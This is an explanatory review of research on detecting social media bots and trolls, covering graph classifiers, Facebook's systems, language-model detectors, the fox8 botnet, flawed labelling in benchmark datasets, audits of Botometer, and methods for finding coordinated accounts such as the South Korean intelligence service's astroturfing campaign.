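A, B and C are tables of weights that training adjusts. Followers and followed accounts have separate weights because following a bot and having a bot as a follower are different kinds of evidence. If Dana's own features are ambiguous but most of Dana's followers look like fake accounts, the update can make a "bot" result more likely. After a second update, an account's numbers also reflect accounts two links away.

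BotRGCN's developers tested it on TwiBot-20, a Twitter dataset with 229,573 users, 11,826 of them labelled. Feng (2021) reported in *TwiBot-20* that earlier detectors did worse on this dataset than their developers had claimed. BotRGCN classified 84.6 percent of the test accounts correctly, compared with 81.9 percent for a random forest that used only basic account metadata. Botometer, a ready-made public service, classified 55.8 percent correctly, but it was at a disadvantage because BotRGCN had trained on other accounts from the same dataset.

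For *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) collected data on a million Twitter users by following links outwards from the account of a machine-learning conference. They ran 35 detectors on this dataset and eight older ones. The five best detectors on both TwiBot-22 and the earlier TwiBot-20 were graph-based. BotRGCN had the highest accuracy on TwiBot-22, at 79.7 percent.

Accuracy can be misleading when most accounts are human. An older detector, EvolveBot, was 71.1 percent accurate on TwiBot-22 even though it was very bad at finding bots. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, was 14.1 out of 100, compared with 57.5 for BotRGCN. How much the graph's links help depends heavily on the model. When Feng and colleagues removed the graph, BotRGCN's F1 score fell by 16.3 points to 41.2, while another graph model, RGT, lost only 1.7 points and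 EvolveBot lost 0.1.

Graph detectors also have practical drawbacks. Some of the 35 methods couldn't handle a dataset as large as TwiBot-22, and all graph methods need connection data that outsiders can rarely collect in bulk any more. They may also mistake a genuine user for a bot because many bots follow that person, even though users don't choose their followers.

### Facebook's own systems

A platform already has the full graph of connections between its accounts. In 2021 Teng Xu and colleagues described Deep Entity Classification, a system that Facebook used to find abusive accounts that its other defences had missed. It relies on features of an account's friends and of their friends. An operator can give a fake account a plausible photograph, an ordinary biography and a slow posting schedule, but has far less control over the age and behaviour of the accounts it is friends with. Arranging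 both for thousands of fake accounts would be expensive.

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes how Facebook extracts features for every account in its graph and uses a neural network to compress them into a much shorter list. A separate set of decision trees for each type of abuse (spam, fake accounts, scams and hijacked accounts) then gives a yes-or-no answer. Unlike in a random forest, each new tree in a set corrects the errors of the ones before it. Xu and colleagues trained the neural network on a large number of automatically generated labels, and the trees on a smaller number of careful human labels.

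Facebook estimated that the system reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27 percent beyond what its other methods achieved. Outsiders can't check that figure, and it covers all kinds of abuse, so it doesn't show how well the system finds political trolls. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* also points out that people can label examples of abuse only if its effects are visible. Spam is easy to see, but a troll who is still building an audience may not have done anything yet that a reviewer would recognise as abuse.

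Facebook has also used the order and timing of accounts' actions. *TIES* (2020) describes a model that takes an account's interactions over time with posts, Pages, groups and other accounts and turns them into a list of numbers. That list can be used to identify fake accounts directly or as extra input for other classifiers.

### Classifiers for human trolls

Detecting trolls requires different classifiers than detecting bots, because posts typed by people show few signs of automation. But troll factories give many employees the same topics and targets, which can leave a pattern in what they write.

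In 2020 Meysam Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether content alone was enough to identify trolls. They trained classifiers on posts from Russian, Chinese and Venezuelan operations on Twitter and a Russian operation on Reddit. For comparison, they used random samples of ordinary American users and of users interested in politics. They trained and tested the classifiers month by month on five prediction tasks. The classifiers performed well across countries and platforms, and could often follow a campaign from one month to the next even when it used different accounts.

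In 2020, Jane Im and colleagues used a classifier to look for Russian trolls that Twitter might have missed. They trained it on the language and behaviour of known IRA accounts and 170,000 control accounts. In cross-validation, it had an AUC of 0.989 and a precision of 78.5 percent. They then applied it to active accounts that had mentioned leading journalists, and estimated that Russian trolls accounted for up to 2.6 percent of those mentions.

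That estimate is best read as an upper limit on the number of accounts that resembled the IRA's. Even in cross-validation, about one flagged account in five was a control. Resemblance also doesn't show who runs an account, as Twitter argued in 2019. Both classifiers, like other detectors trained on takedown data, are limited to the kinds of trolls that platforms had already caught.

Some public tools rate accounts by their conduct, without trying to establish whether they are automated or fake. Bot Sentinel rates accounts from 0 to 100 percent according to how likely they are to be engaged in "nefarious activities". Despite the tool's name, accounts run by people can also get bad ratings, as Bot Sentinel's *Ratings and Scores* (2020) explains. Someone who harasses others under their own name could therefore score highly without being a bot or a paid troll.

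### Language models as detectors

Language models can classify an account from its posts without a researcher choosing which features of the text to count. In the simplest version, a model such as RoBERTa turns the posts into numbers, and a classifier uses them to predict whether the account is a bot. Feng and colleagues found that RoBERTa had an accuracy of 97.0 percent on a Twitter dataset from 2015, 75.5 percent on TwiBot-20 and 72.1 percent on TwiBot-22. It did worse than the best graph models on the two newer datasets, partly because many bots mix their own messages with text copied from real users.

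Newer systems give a large language model a description of an account and ask it to classify the account. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) introduced a detector that analyzes each kind of information about a user separately, then combines the results. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2024 and found reports of accuracy above 98 percent on particular benchmarks, as well as experiments in which language models helped bots evade detection.

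### When software writes the posts

Many older detectors were built on the assumption that automated text would be repetitive or clumsy. ChatGPT made that assumption unsafe, and Yang and Menczer (2023) documented an early case in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which often appeared in ChatGPT's refusals and which careless operators had posted by accident. Most of the accounts they found belonged to people discussing ChatGPT, but some of the others linked to the same three suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer followed those links and identified a network of 1,140 bots, which they named "fox8" after one of the sites.

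Botometer detected almost none of the 1,140 accounts. Most were more than seven years old, and they posted a believable mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Botometer's developers had also trained it before ChatGPT existed.

Yang and Menczer then tried OpenAI's tool for recognising AI-written text, which OpenAI later withdrew. They averaged its scores over each account's tweets and tested it on the fox8 bots and an equal number of human accounts. With the threshold that worked best on those same accounts, the F1 score was 0.84 out of 1. When they applied the method to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 (41 percent). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Very short posts caused many of the errors, since even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold.

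Researchers have since improved text detectors by training them on more realistic examples. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) imitated what an operator might do. They had a language model describe the interests and opinions of real Reddit and Telegram users, based on each user's earlier conversations. A second model then wrote a reply in the user's place, about as long as the real one. In half of the set-ups, they also gave this model the user's responses in similar discussions. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI-written messages in 17 languages.

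The best detector had an AUC of 0.969 on single messages from this collection, but the highest AUC on single tweets from the fox8 benchmark was only 0.722. Averaging the scores of all of an account's tweets raised the AUC to 0.989, and 20 tweets per account were enough to reach about 0.97. A slight tendency towards machine-like wording is hard to detect in one tweet but becomes visible across many. An account that uses AI for only a few posts would be harder to catch this way.

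The detector also did slightly worse on text from the larger of the two models that wrote the fake replies, and on replies guided by the user's earlier conversations. Both models date from 2025, and operators now have stronger ones. The fox8 bots are even easier to detect, because they used the ChatGPT of early 2023 and revealed that they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues say nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically.

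*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a detector that combines text with other signals. It uses the language model GPT-2 to process the text in an account's profile. It also writes the account's activity as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and measures how much a standard compression program can shrink the string. Regular patterns shrink more, so a bot that cycles through the same actions stands out. Two other programs estimate how likely it is that AI wrote each tweet.

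TRACE-Bot's benchmark accuracy was 98.46 percent on the fox8 data and 97.50 percent on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated bots. Wang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that this accuracy comes from combining signals. When they removed the tweet data, including the estimates of AI authorship, accuracy fell to 98.03 percent on fox8, a difference of about two accounts in a test set of roughly 456, and rose to 98.45 percent on BotSim-24. Profile data alone matched the full system on fox8 and beat it on BotSim-24, with 99.00 percent. Tweet data alone reached 82.24 percent on fox8 and 79.50 percent on BotSim-24.

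The fox8 profiles may be easy to recognise, because one operator apparently ran all the accounts and many of their descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency. A model can score well on these accounts by learning what that operator's profiles look like, but this would be little help against an operator who writes different ones.

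## How accounts are labelled, and tests of the labels

Every accuracy figure for a bot classifier depends on labels that somebody gave the accounts beforehand. If those labels are wrong, or the labelled accounts are unusual, a classifier can score 98 percent on its benchmark and still do badly on Twitter as a whole. Yang and colleagues, who develop Botometer, write that existing datasets lack ground truth, because researchers haven't agreed on a working definition of a social bot and even experienced researchers can't classify many accounts that mix human and automated behaviour.

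### Where the labels come from

The most common method is hand coding, in which researchers look at an account's profile and posts and decide whether a person runs it. They can't see the login records that might settle the question, so their label describes only how the account looks to an outsider. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) report in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that coders often agree with one another. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, though, because coders may share the same wrong idea about bots. Some teams also drop the accounts on which coders disagree, which removes doubtful labels but makes the test easier, because those accounts are the hard ones to classify.

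Other teams hire crowdworkers, who label accounts online for a small fee. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes an early trial of this approach, using profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren. The average worker did poorly alone, and the researchers still needed experts.

Labels for bought followers are more certain, because a researcher who buys fake followers from a vendor knows they are fake. But they represent only one vendor's stock at one time. Hays and colleagues compared two collections of bought followers and found that they could tell which collection an account came from with 97 percent accuracy, using a single yes-or-no question.

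Researchers can find spammers by setting up decoy accounts, or honeypots, for them to contact. One team ran decoys on Twitter for about eight months from December 2009, and its dataset contains 22,223 accounts that later researchers treated as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) point out in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that the team had called these accounts "content polluters" and had not claimed that they were automated. They nevertheless became the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's 2019 training data. Very few of them were created more than a month before the project began, so creation dates alone largely separate them from the humans in the dataset.

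The website Botwiki lists bots whose owners openly identify them as bots, such as accounts that post computer-generated art. Those labels are reliable, but a detector that recognises these bots may still miss the ones that pose as people. Some researchers instead treat a suspension by the platform as proof that an account was a bot. *VASSL* (2019), which describes a tool for labelling spambots, warns that administrators also ban accounts that are not spambots.

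A dataset also needs human accounts, and researchers have often used those that were easiest to verify. Botometer's training data included 5,918 celebrity accounts. Another collection consisted of people who had followed a particular account and solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to stop software. The account of someone who signs up, posts once and never returns looks very different from a celebrity's, and a classifier trained on few such accounts may well misclassify them as bots.

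The different methods can also produce conflicting labels. When Botometer's developers built the simpler BotometerLite, they tried every combination of eight datasets, and the classifier that did best overall used only five.

### What one question can do

Hays and colleagues trained a small decision tree on each of 11 widely used Twitter datasets. Each tree could ask at most four yes-or-no questions before classifying an account. Other researchers had used hundreds of features or large neural networks on the same data. On seven of the ten datasets that Hays and colleagues could compare with published results, the small trees came within five percentage points of the best accuracy.

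One of these datasets, cresci-2017, accompanied Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues' (2017) *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*. It contains 10,894 bots and 3,474 humans, and a neural network had classified them almost perfectly. Hays and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.98 with a single rule that classified an account as human if it had tweeted the word "earthquake" and as a bot otherwise.

The human accounts in cresci-2017 came from an earlier project on natural disasters, as members of the team behind the dataset later confirmed. When people tweeted "earthquake", an automated account replied and asked them for more information. The accounts in the dataset were supposed to be a random sample of Twitter users who had shown they were real by answering a question.

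TwiBot-20, the dataset on which Feng and colleagues tested their graph network BotRGCN, has a similar weakness. Classifying accounts only by whether Twitter had verified them gives an accuracy of 0.82. A random forest that used basic account metadata was equally accurate, and BotRGCN, which also used posts and the follower graph, was less than three percentage points better. The dataset includes many verified accounts because its collectors started from well-known users and worked outwards through their connections. They automatically labelled every verified account human, but discarded other accounts if the crowdworkers disagreed too much.

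If bots really differed from people in one or two obvious ways, a short decision tree would be enough to detect them in every dataset. To check this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. With TwiBot-20 left out, the forest scored 0.78 on the kinds of data it had trained on and 0.55 on TwiBot-20.

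The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of the datasets. The number of questions is the maximum that the small tree could apply to any account.

| Dataset | How the collectors found the accounts | Small tree trained on the same dataset | Forest trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | Links outwards from well-known users | 0.80 (1 question) | 0.55 |
| cresci-2017 | Spam campaigns, bought followers, "earthquake" tweets | 0.97 (1 question) | 0.84 |
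| midterm-2018 | Hashtags about the 2018 US elections | 0.95 (1 question) | 0.77 |
| caverlee-2011 | Decoy accounts | 0.90 (2 questions) | 0.57 |
| stock-2018 | Heavy tweeting about stocks | 0.80 (3 questions) | 0.56 |
| gilani-2017 | Twitter's live stream of posts | 0.76 (3 questions) | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | Retweets of Italian posts | 0.71 (4 questions) | 0.53 |

A rule that works almost perfectly inside one dataset and fails outside it must depend on something peculiar to that dataset. The earthquake and verification rules both work because of how the collectors found or labelled their accounts. A larger model trained on the same data can learn the same shortcuts, but they are much harder to notice among a thousand features. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't reveal them, because the test accounts come from the same collection and have the same peculiarities.

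The exceptions in the table fit this explanation. Models did better on cresci-2017 and midterm-2018, and Hays and colleagues attribute this to accounts that appear in more than one dataset and to similar collection methods.

Botometer's fourth version trained a separate random forest for each type of bot, which was meant to handle the differences between datasets. Hays and colleagues found that bots of the same type vary more than this design assumes. A small decision tree could identify which of seven datasets a spammer came from with 97 percent accuracy. One group of spammers, for example, mostly tweeted in Italian. Human accounts also differed between datasets, and a tree identified which of six they came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with less than 0.17 for guessing.

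Two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, and some of the creators of cresci-2017 replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They argue that nobody could build the unbiased dataset that Hays and colleagues seem to want. Bots come in botnets, each with a single operator, so the bots in any collection will resemble one another. Researchers also can't draw a random sample of all bots, because most operators try to stay hidden. They also call it unfair to compare a general detector with a tiny decision tree fitted to one dataset, especially if the tree uses a feature, such as verification, that helped determine the labels.

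The reply's point about botnets is good, but it explains only why the bots look alike. In the two most striking examples, the human accounts were the unusual ones, and nobody was hiding them. The objection that the comparison was unfair also misunderstands the purpose of the small decision trees, which Hays and colleagues explicitly did not propose as useful detectors. The reply is more convincing about scope, because Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labelled accounts. Their results don't apply to methods that look for groups of accounts acting together.

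The two sides largely agree on the main question. Cresci and colleagues write in their reply that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and that earlier researchers, including Botometer's own team, had already reported that classifiers generalise badly. Other tests support this. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) reviews an experiment in which Torusdağ and colleagues ran four detectors on 20 public datasets. All four did well on the data their developers had used and worse on other data, although Botometer did best.

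### A high score from account history

The same questions apply to newer results. In *Account-history features for social bot detection* (June 2026), Katyal argued that detectors should rely mainly on facts that a language model can't rewrite, such as an account's age and its numbers of followers and posts. Katyal trained a random forest on 24 such features, using 2,432 Twitter accounts, 1,045 of them labelled "bot".

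The forest had an AUC of 0.977, so it would rank a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human about 98% of the time. A forest that used only an account's description and one of its tweets had an AUC of 0.830, and adding these features to the first forest's raised the AUC only to 0.981.

Of the accounts labelled human, 46 percent were verified, compared with 1 percent of those labelled bots. The data date from 2017 and 2018, when Twitter did not yet sell verification and the badge mostly marked public figures and organisations. The geometric mean number of followers was nearly 10,000 for the humans and about 175 for the bots. The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish prominent accounts from obscure ones.

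Verification alone can't explain the result, since a classifier that used only the badge would have an AUC of about 0.73. Katyal also removed the badge along with five other profile features, and the AUC barely changed. But the forest could still recognise prominent people by their follower counts and the age of their accounts. The labels also came from a manual review of the profiles, so if the reviewers took a missing photograph or a low follower count as a sign of a bot, the forest could score well just by reproducing their judgement.

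The forest needed testing on labelled accounts from another source, but Katyal had none and used a sample of 100 unlabelled accounts from TwiBot-20 instead. The forest gave its highest scores to accounts with almost no followers, an empty profile, and a handle made up of a name and a string of digits. These may be bots, but many people also open an account and then lose interest.

Katyal also altered the bots' tweets to have fewer links, hashtags and capital letters, as a language model might. The AUC of the text-only forest fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The AUC of the account-history forest stayed at 0.981 because none of its features depend on the tweets. An operator who wanted to defeat that forest would buy old accounts. Most of the fox8 bots were old accounts, and account age was the most important feature in Katyal's combined model.

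### Audits of Botometer

Two German-speaking research teams tested Botometer on accounts they thought they could identify as human or bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, deliberately chose easy cases. The human accounts included those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots were openly declared. They added a dataset that Botometer's developers had labelled and used to train the tool. Then they collected Botometer's scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

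Botometer's AUC was 0.85 for all the accounts, below the 0.94 its developers had reported for their own data. It was 0.93 for separating American politicians from bots, but only 0.76 for separating German politicians from German bots.

The number of people wrongly flagged as bots depends on how common bots are, but AUC doesn't. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their data to imitate a population in which 15 percent of accounts were bots, and applied the 0.76 threshold from an earlier study of German elections. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2. Among 100,000 accounts, Botometer would catch 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and wrongly flag about 2,100 (2.5 percent) of the 85,000 humans, who would make up 41 percent of the flagged accounts. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, precision fell to 0.24.

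The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27 percent of the newly collected bots scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4 percent of the German politicians and 0.6 percent of the American ones. A researcher who collected scores on a different day would have classified a different set of accounts as bots.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found one who did, by automatically copying Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. This seems to answer the objection, but the audit has limits. Openly declared bots may be easier or harder to detect than deceptive ones, so the recall of 0.2 may not hold for political bots. The 15 percent base rate is also a doubtful estimate for Twitter,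 because Botometer's developers produced it with an earlier version of the same tool.

The developers later added Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's accounts to Botometer's training data. This was a sensible way to improve the tool, but nobody could then use those accounts to test the new version independently. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers also added members of Congress between April 2018 and May 2019. They found that the share of members on Twitter whom Botometer scored above 0.5 fell from 47 percent to 0.4 percent over that period. In May 2019, Botometer still flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of staff at the German news agency dpa.

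Gallwitz and Kreil also checked accounts that Botometer had flagged in two larger sets, because lists of prominent people can't show what happens in ordinary use. For the first set, they repeated a study of the Twitter followers of German political parties. The original researchers had reported that 9.9 percent were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil used the same threshold in May 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8 percent, or 270,572 accounts. They sorted these by score, took every 2,500th, examined the resulting 109 by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once.

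The second set came from a study of tweets about vaccines, whose researchers shared their list of 197,971 flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132, of which 11 no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the remaining 121 were run by people without any automation. These people included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal contained the word "vaccinations". The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as posting job offers in research.

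From this, Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed" and that they have yet to see one credible malicious social bot. Their samples don't support such a broad conclusion. Although they found none in 109 accounts, the true share could still be nearly 3 percent, or more than 7,000 of the flagged party followers. The 11 missing accounts could have included bots that Twitter had removed. Gallwitz and Kreil also checked the accounts themselves, knowing that Botometer had flagged every one, and Kreil had already given a talk about social bots called "The army that never existed". However, they published the handles with a comment on each, so others could check their judgements. Most studies that counted bots had not made this possible.

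Yang and colleagues, who develop Botometer, accuse critics of cherry-picking small groups of accounts with many false positives and then arguing that no detection tool works. In a later reply, Cresci and colleagues add that public figures' accounts are unrepresentative because media teams often run them. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their definition of a bot as they went along, for instance by counting automated news-headline accounts as human.

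The charge of cherry-picking is fair for the Nobel laureates but not for the 121 accounts, which Gallwitz and Kreil selected by a fixed rule from another team's results. A stricter definition of automation would change some labels, but dozens would have to change for Botometer's precision in that study to be acceptable. Gallwitz and Kreil also report that two unrelated groups checked Botometer's results by hand. One found no bots among 500 accounts in a debate about masks, although Botometer had flagged 29. The other found one automated account among 68 that Botometer had flagged.

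These results cast serious doubt on studies that used Botometer to count bots without checking its output. They are much weaker evidence about how many bots existed, because neither of Gallwitz and Kreil's samples included accounts that Botometer had classified as human. Both sides recommend that researchers label some of the accounts in their own data by hand. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for social scientists, calls this the best solution for accounts unlike those in the training data, though it is not always feasible.

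### How well people recognise bots

Labelling by hand only helps if people can recognise bots, and experiments give reason to doubt that they can. For the 2017 paper that introduced the earthquake dataset, Cresci and colleagues asked crowdworkers to classify accounts that included "social spambots", which imitated ordinary users more closely than older spambots did. Some had promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, and others had advertised a phone app or products on Amazon. The crowdworkers could recognise traditional spambots but generally failed to spot the social ones.

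The crowdworkers probably failed because a social spambot can have a believable profile and mostly ordinary posts. It can be recognised by the many other accounts promoting the same candidate or app, but somebody looking at one profile can't see them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser think experienced researchers can still identify such accounts by combining classifiers with detailed manual investigation, but they did not test this.

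People are also biased towards seeing bots in accounts whose opinions they disagree with, according to Hays and colleagues. They cite two 2021 studies of how political beliefs affect these judgements, one by Harry Yaojun Yan and colleagues and the other by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues.

A bias like this can get into a classifier without lowering its measured accuracy. Suppose most of the coders for a dataset are on the left and label some outspoken conservatives as bots. A classifier trained on those labels may treat conservative vocabulary as a sign of automation. When its developers test it on other accounts from the same dataset, the coders' mistakes will count as correct answers. A politically balanced group of coders would help, but adding more coders with similar views would make the labels look more reliable without making them more accurate.

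Gallwitz and Kreil argue that coders who have read news stories saying Twitter is full of bots will label more accounts as bots, particularly if they have a narrow idea of how normal people use the site. Many of those stories were based on Botometer, so its past results may have influenced the labels used to train its later versions.

Cresci and colleagues recommend in their reply that several people label each account independently, using published criteria. They also suggest recording how automated an account is instead of forcing a choice between "bot" and "human". This would suit accounts like one in the vaccine sample, belonging to a hospital doctor who used a commercial service to post about hospital topics. It would also make disagreements about definitions easier to see, but it would not help coders with accounts that hide their automation well.

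### Removal lists as labels

Platforms have private data about each account, so for some purposes the accounts they remove provide better labels than any outsider could produce. For example, Twitter's archive of Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts identifies trolls whose posts alone might never have exposed them.

An account's presence on a removal list doesn't show whether software ran it. IRA employees wrote many of their posts by hand, so a classifier trained to call all of the agency's accounts "bots" would learn the habits of trolls. Platforms also remove accounts for many other reasons, including ordinary spam. Some entries are wrong, too. Twitter, for example, mistook Venezuelan accounts for the IRA's.

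The accounts that a platform leaves up are a bigger problem. Researchers usually compare removed accounts with a sample of other users and label everyone in that sample genuine, but some may belong to operations that the platform has missed. Most of the control accounts that Jane Im and colleagues' troll classifier flagged were probably genuine. If any were undiscovered trolls, they were wrongly counted as the classifier's errors, and researchers can't tell from the labels whether this happened.

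Many researchers share only the ID numbers of the accounts they have labelled, so others must download the profiles and posts again, which they can't do once an account has been removed. Hays and colleagues left out two datasets because too much time had passed to collect the accounts again. Testing a detector only on the accounts that can still be downloaded is incomplete, since the missing ones may include the bots that Twitter found easiest to catch.

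Lists of accounts that platforms have removed are more useful for finding a detector's weaknesses than for proving that it works. A detector that misses most of a network removed on strong evidence has a serious weakness, but one that catches every account may only have learned to recognise that network, especially if some of its accounts were in the training data. A harder test is to train the detector on some networks and test it on others run by different operators. For more certain labels, researchers can use accounts that a court has identified, or run their own bots in a simulation.

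## Finding accounts that act together

An operation can get past a classifier that scores one account at a time if each of its accounts looks ordinary. Such accounts fooled the crowdworkers in Cresci and colleagues' experiment. One account sharing an obscure article about a mayoral race is unremarkable, but if forty accounts share it within the same minute, and shared another obscure article together the day before, that is hard to explain as a coincidence. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators can adjust each account's activity to avoid detection, but that the accounts only have much effect when they act together.

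Group methods work whether people or software run the accounts, so they can find trolls as well as bots. Most of them don't need labelled accounts for training, although researchers still need labels to test them. Research on coordination has grown quickly since 2018, and Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 122 papers on it.

### From shared posts to clusters

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general method for detecting coordination and showed that several earlier methods were special cases of it. They assumed that genuine users act more or less independently, so they treated surprising similarity between accounts as evidence of coordination.

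The researcher first chooses a behavioural trace, something coordinated accounts would probably have in common, such as the links they share, the posts they retweet, their images or their posting times. The researcher also removes accounts with very little activity, because two accounts with one retweet each can match perfectly by chance. The researcher then links each remaining account to the items it shared and gives popular items less weight, because unrelated accounts often mention the same celebrity.

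The researcher then calculates how similar each pair of accounts is. This produces a similarity network, in which a strong link joins two accounts that behave unusually alike. The researcher deletes the weak links, often keeping only the top 0.5 or 1 percent, and treats each group of accounts that remains connected as a cluster. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting the clusters by hand.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 accounts, and the researcher gives each post a weight of ln(1000/n), where n is the number of accounts that shared it and ln is the natural logarithm. A post with 500 sharers has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. A post with five sharers has a weight of ln 200, or about 5.30. Accounts A, B and C shared the following posts:

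| Post | Sharers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular post | 500 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Rare post 1 | 5 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| Rare post 2 | 5 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| Rare post 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.30 |

Cosine similarity compares two of these columns. The researcher multiplies the two accounts' numbers for each post, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the columns' lengths. A column's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 0 for accounts that shared none of the same posts and 1 for accounts that shared the same posts in the same proportions.

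For A and B, the sum is 5.30² + 5.30², or about 56.14, and the lengths are 7.525 and 7.493, so the similarity is 0.996. A and C have only the popular post in common. Their sum is 0.48 and C's length is 5.343, so the similarity is 0.012. If every post had counted equally, the similarity would have been 0.82 for A and B and 0.41 for A and C. A and C would have looked half as similar as A and B just because both had shared a post that half the accounts in the dataset shared.

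With a threshold of 0.9, A and B stay linked and C drops out. But A and B would also score 0.996 if their owners sang in the same choir and the two rare posts announced its concerts. A threshold set to keep the top 0.5 percent of links will always keep some, even in a dataset with no coordinated accounts.

### What different traces find

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data. For tweets around the 2018 US midterm elections, they linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. They reasoned that an operator can have a language model reword every post but will probably keep the hashtags to reach the intended audience. They found 1,809 accounts whose hashtag sequences matched another account's.

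In the network for one of those days, the largest cluster had 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app posted a message to President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. If those users were real people who had signed up to protest, the accounts were coordinated and automated but not fake.

A Twitter account can change its handle, the name after the @ sign, and another account can then take the old one. Pacheco and colleagues searched for handles that had passed between accounts and found six accounts that shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts appeared to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. Shared handles are better evidence of deception than shared hashtags, because genuine supporters often use the same hashtags but have little reason to swap handles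 with their opponents.

In a third dataset, about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, shared images revealed three clusters with 315 accounts in total. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. Many of the accounts had low Botometer scores, and Pacheco and colleagues conclude that a search for bots alone would miss much of the coordination.

### Accounts named in court

To test these methods, researchers need a list of accounts known to have acted together, and one of the best lists comes from a South Korean court. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) studies a secret campaign by South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) during the 2012 presidential election. Astroturfing means passing off an organised campaign as the independent views of ordinary citizens.

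Days before the election, an opposition politician found an NIS agent in an office that the service used for the campaign. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors still found emails that contained account names, passwords and the names of the agents responsible. The court proceedings list 1,008 names used by 716 accounts. Prosecutors identified the accounts through emails and shared posting software, so the list, unlike many others, doesn't depend on how suspicious the accounts' tweets looked.

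Keller and colleagues looked for these accounts in a 10 percent sample of Twitter, which contained 75 million tweets from accounts set to Korean. The known NIS accounts had written about 100,000 original tweets in the sample, and about 45,000 of these were tweets that several NIS accounts had posted. More than 85 percent of the matching tweets appeared within a minute of each other. Keller and colleagues call this "co-tweeting". Many agents used TweetDeck, a program that lets one person post from several accounts.

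The agents had little reason to be more careful. They reported their numbers of tweets and new followers to a superior, who doesn't seem to have rewarded them for creating convincing personas. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which employees who don't share their employer's goal do whatever the employer measures. Other paid operations are likely to have the same problem, so Keller and colleagues expected them to leave similar traces.

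Keller and colleagues then searched the whole sample for agents the court had missed. The largest group of co-tweeting accounts had 730 members, 68 of them on the court's list. Other groups were bots that posted about unrelated subjects, or accounts that had used a stock phrase such as a request to follow back. The researchers combined co-tweeting with two measures based on retweets and identified 834 more suspects. Like the known agents, the suspects posted mostly in office hours and less at weekends.

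Most of the suspects had also gone silent after the NIS was exposed. Of those found through co-tweeting, 7.7 percent were still active when the researchers checked later, compared with 0.5 percent of the known NIS accounts and 40.1 percent of randomly chosen users. If wrongly flagged people were as likely as other users to stay active, these figures put the share of genuine users among the co-tweeting suspects at roughly 18 percent. That error rate is low enough to guide an investigation but too high for automatic suspensions.

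### Tests across many campaigns

In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) tested whether other operations left the traces they had found in South Korea. They collected 46 campaigns, nearly all from Twitter's archive, and analysed the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They flagged an account if it had posted the same original tweet as another account within a minute, or if it had retweeted the same tweets as another account within a minute at least ten times. On average, this rule flagged 74 percent of a campaign's accounts.

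To find out how many genuine users the rule would flag, they built comparison groups for six cases. They matched each campaign account with a user in the target country who posted about as often. For a second, harder comparison, they chose users who also tweeted the campaign's hashtags at the same time. In the Internet Research Agency's (IRA) American campaign, the rule flagged more than 80 percent of the IRA accounts and about 1 percent of the comparison users.

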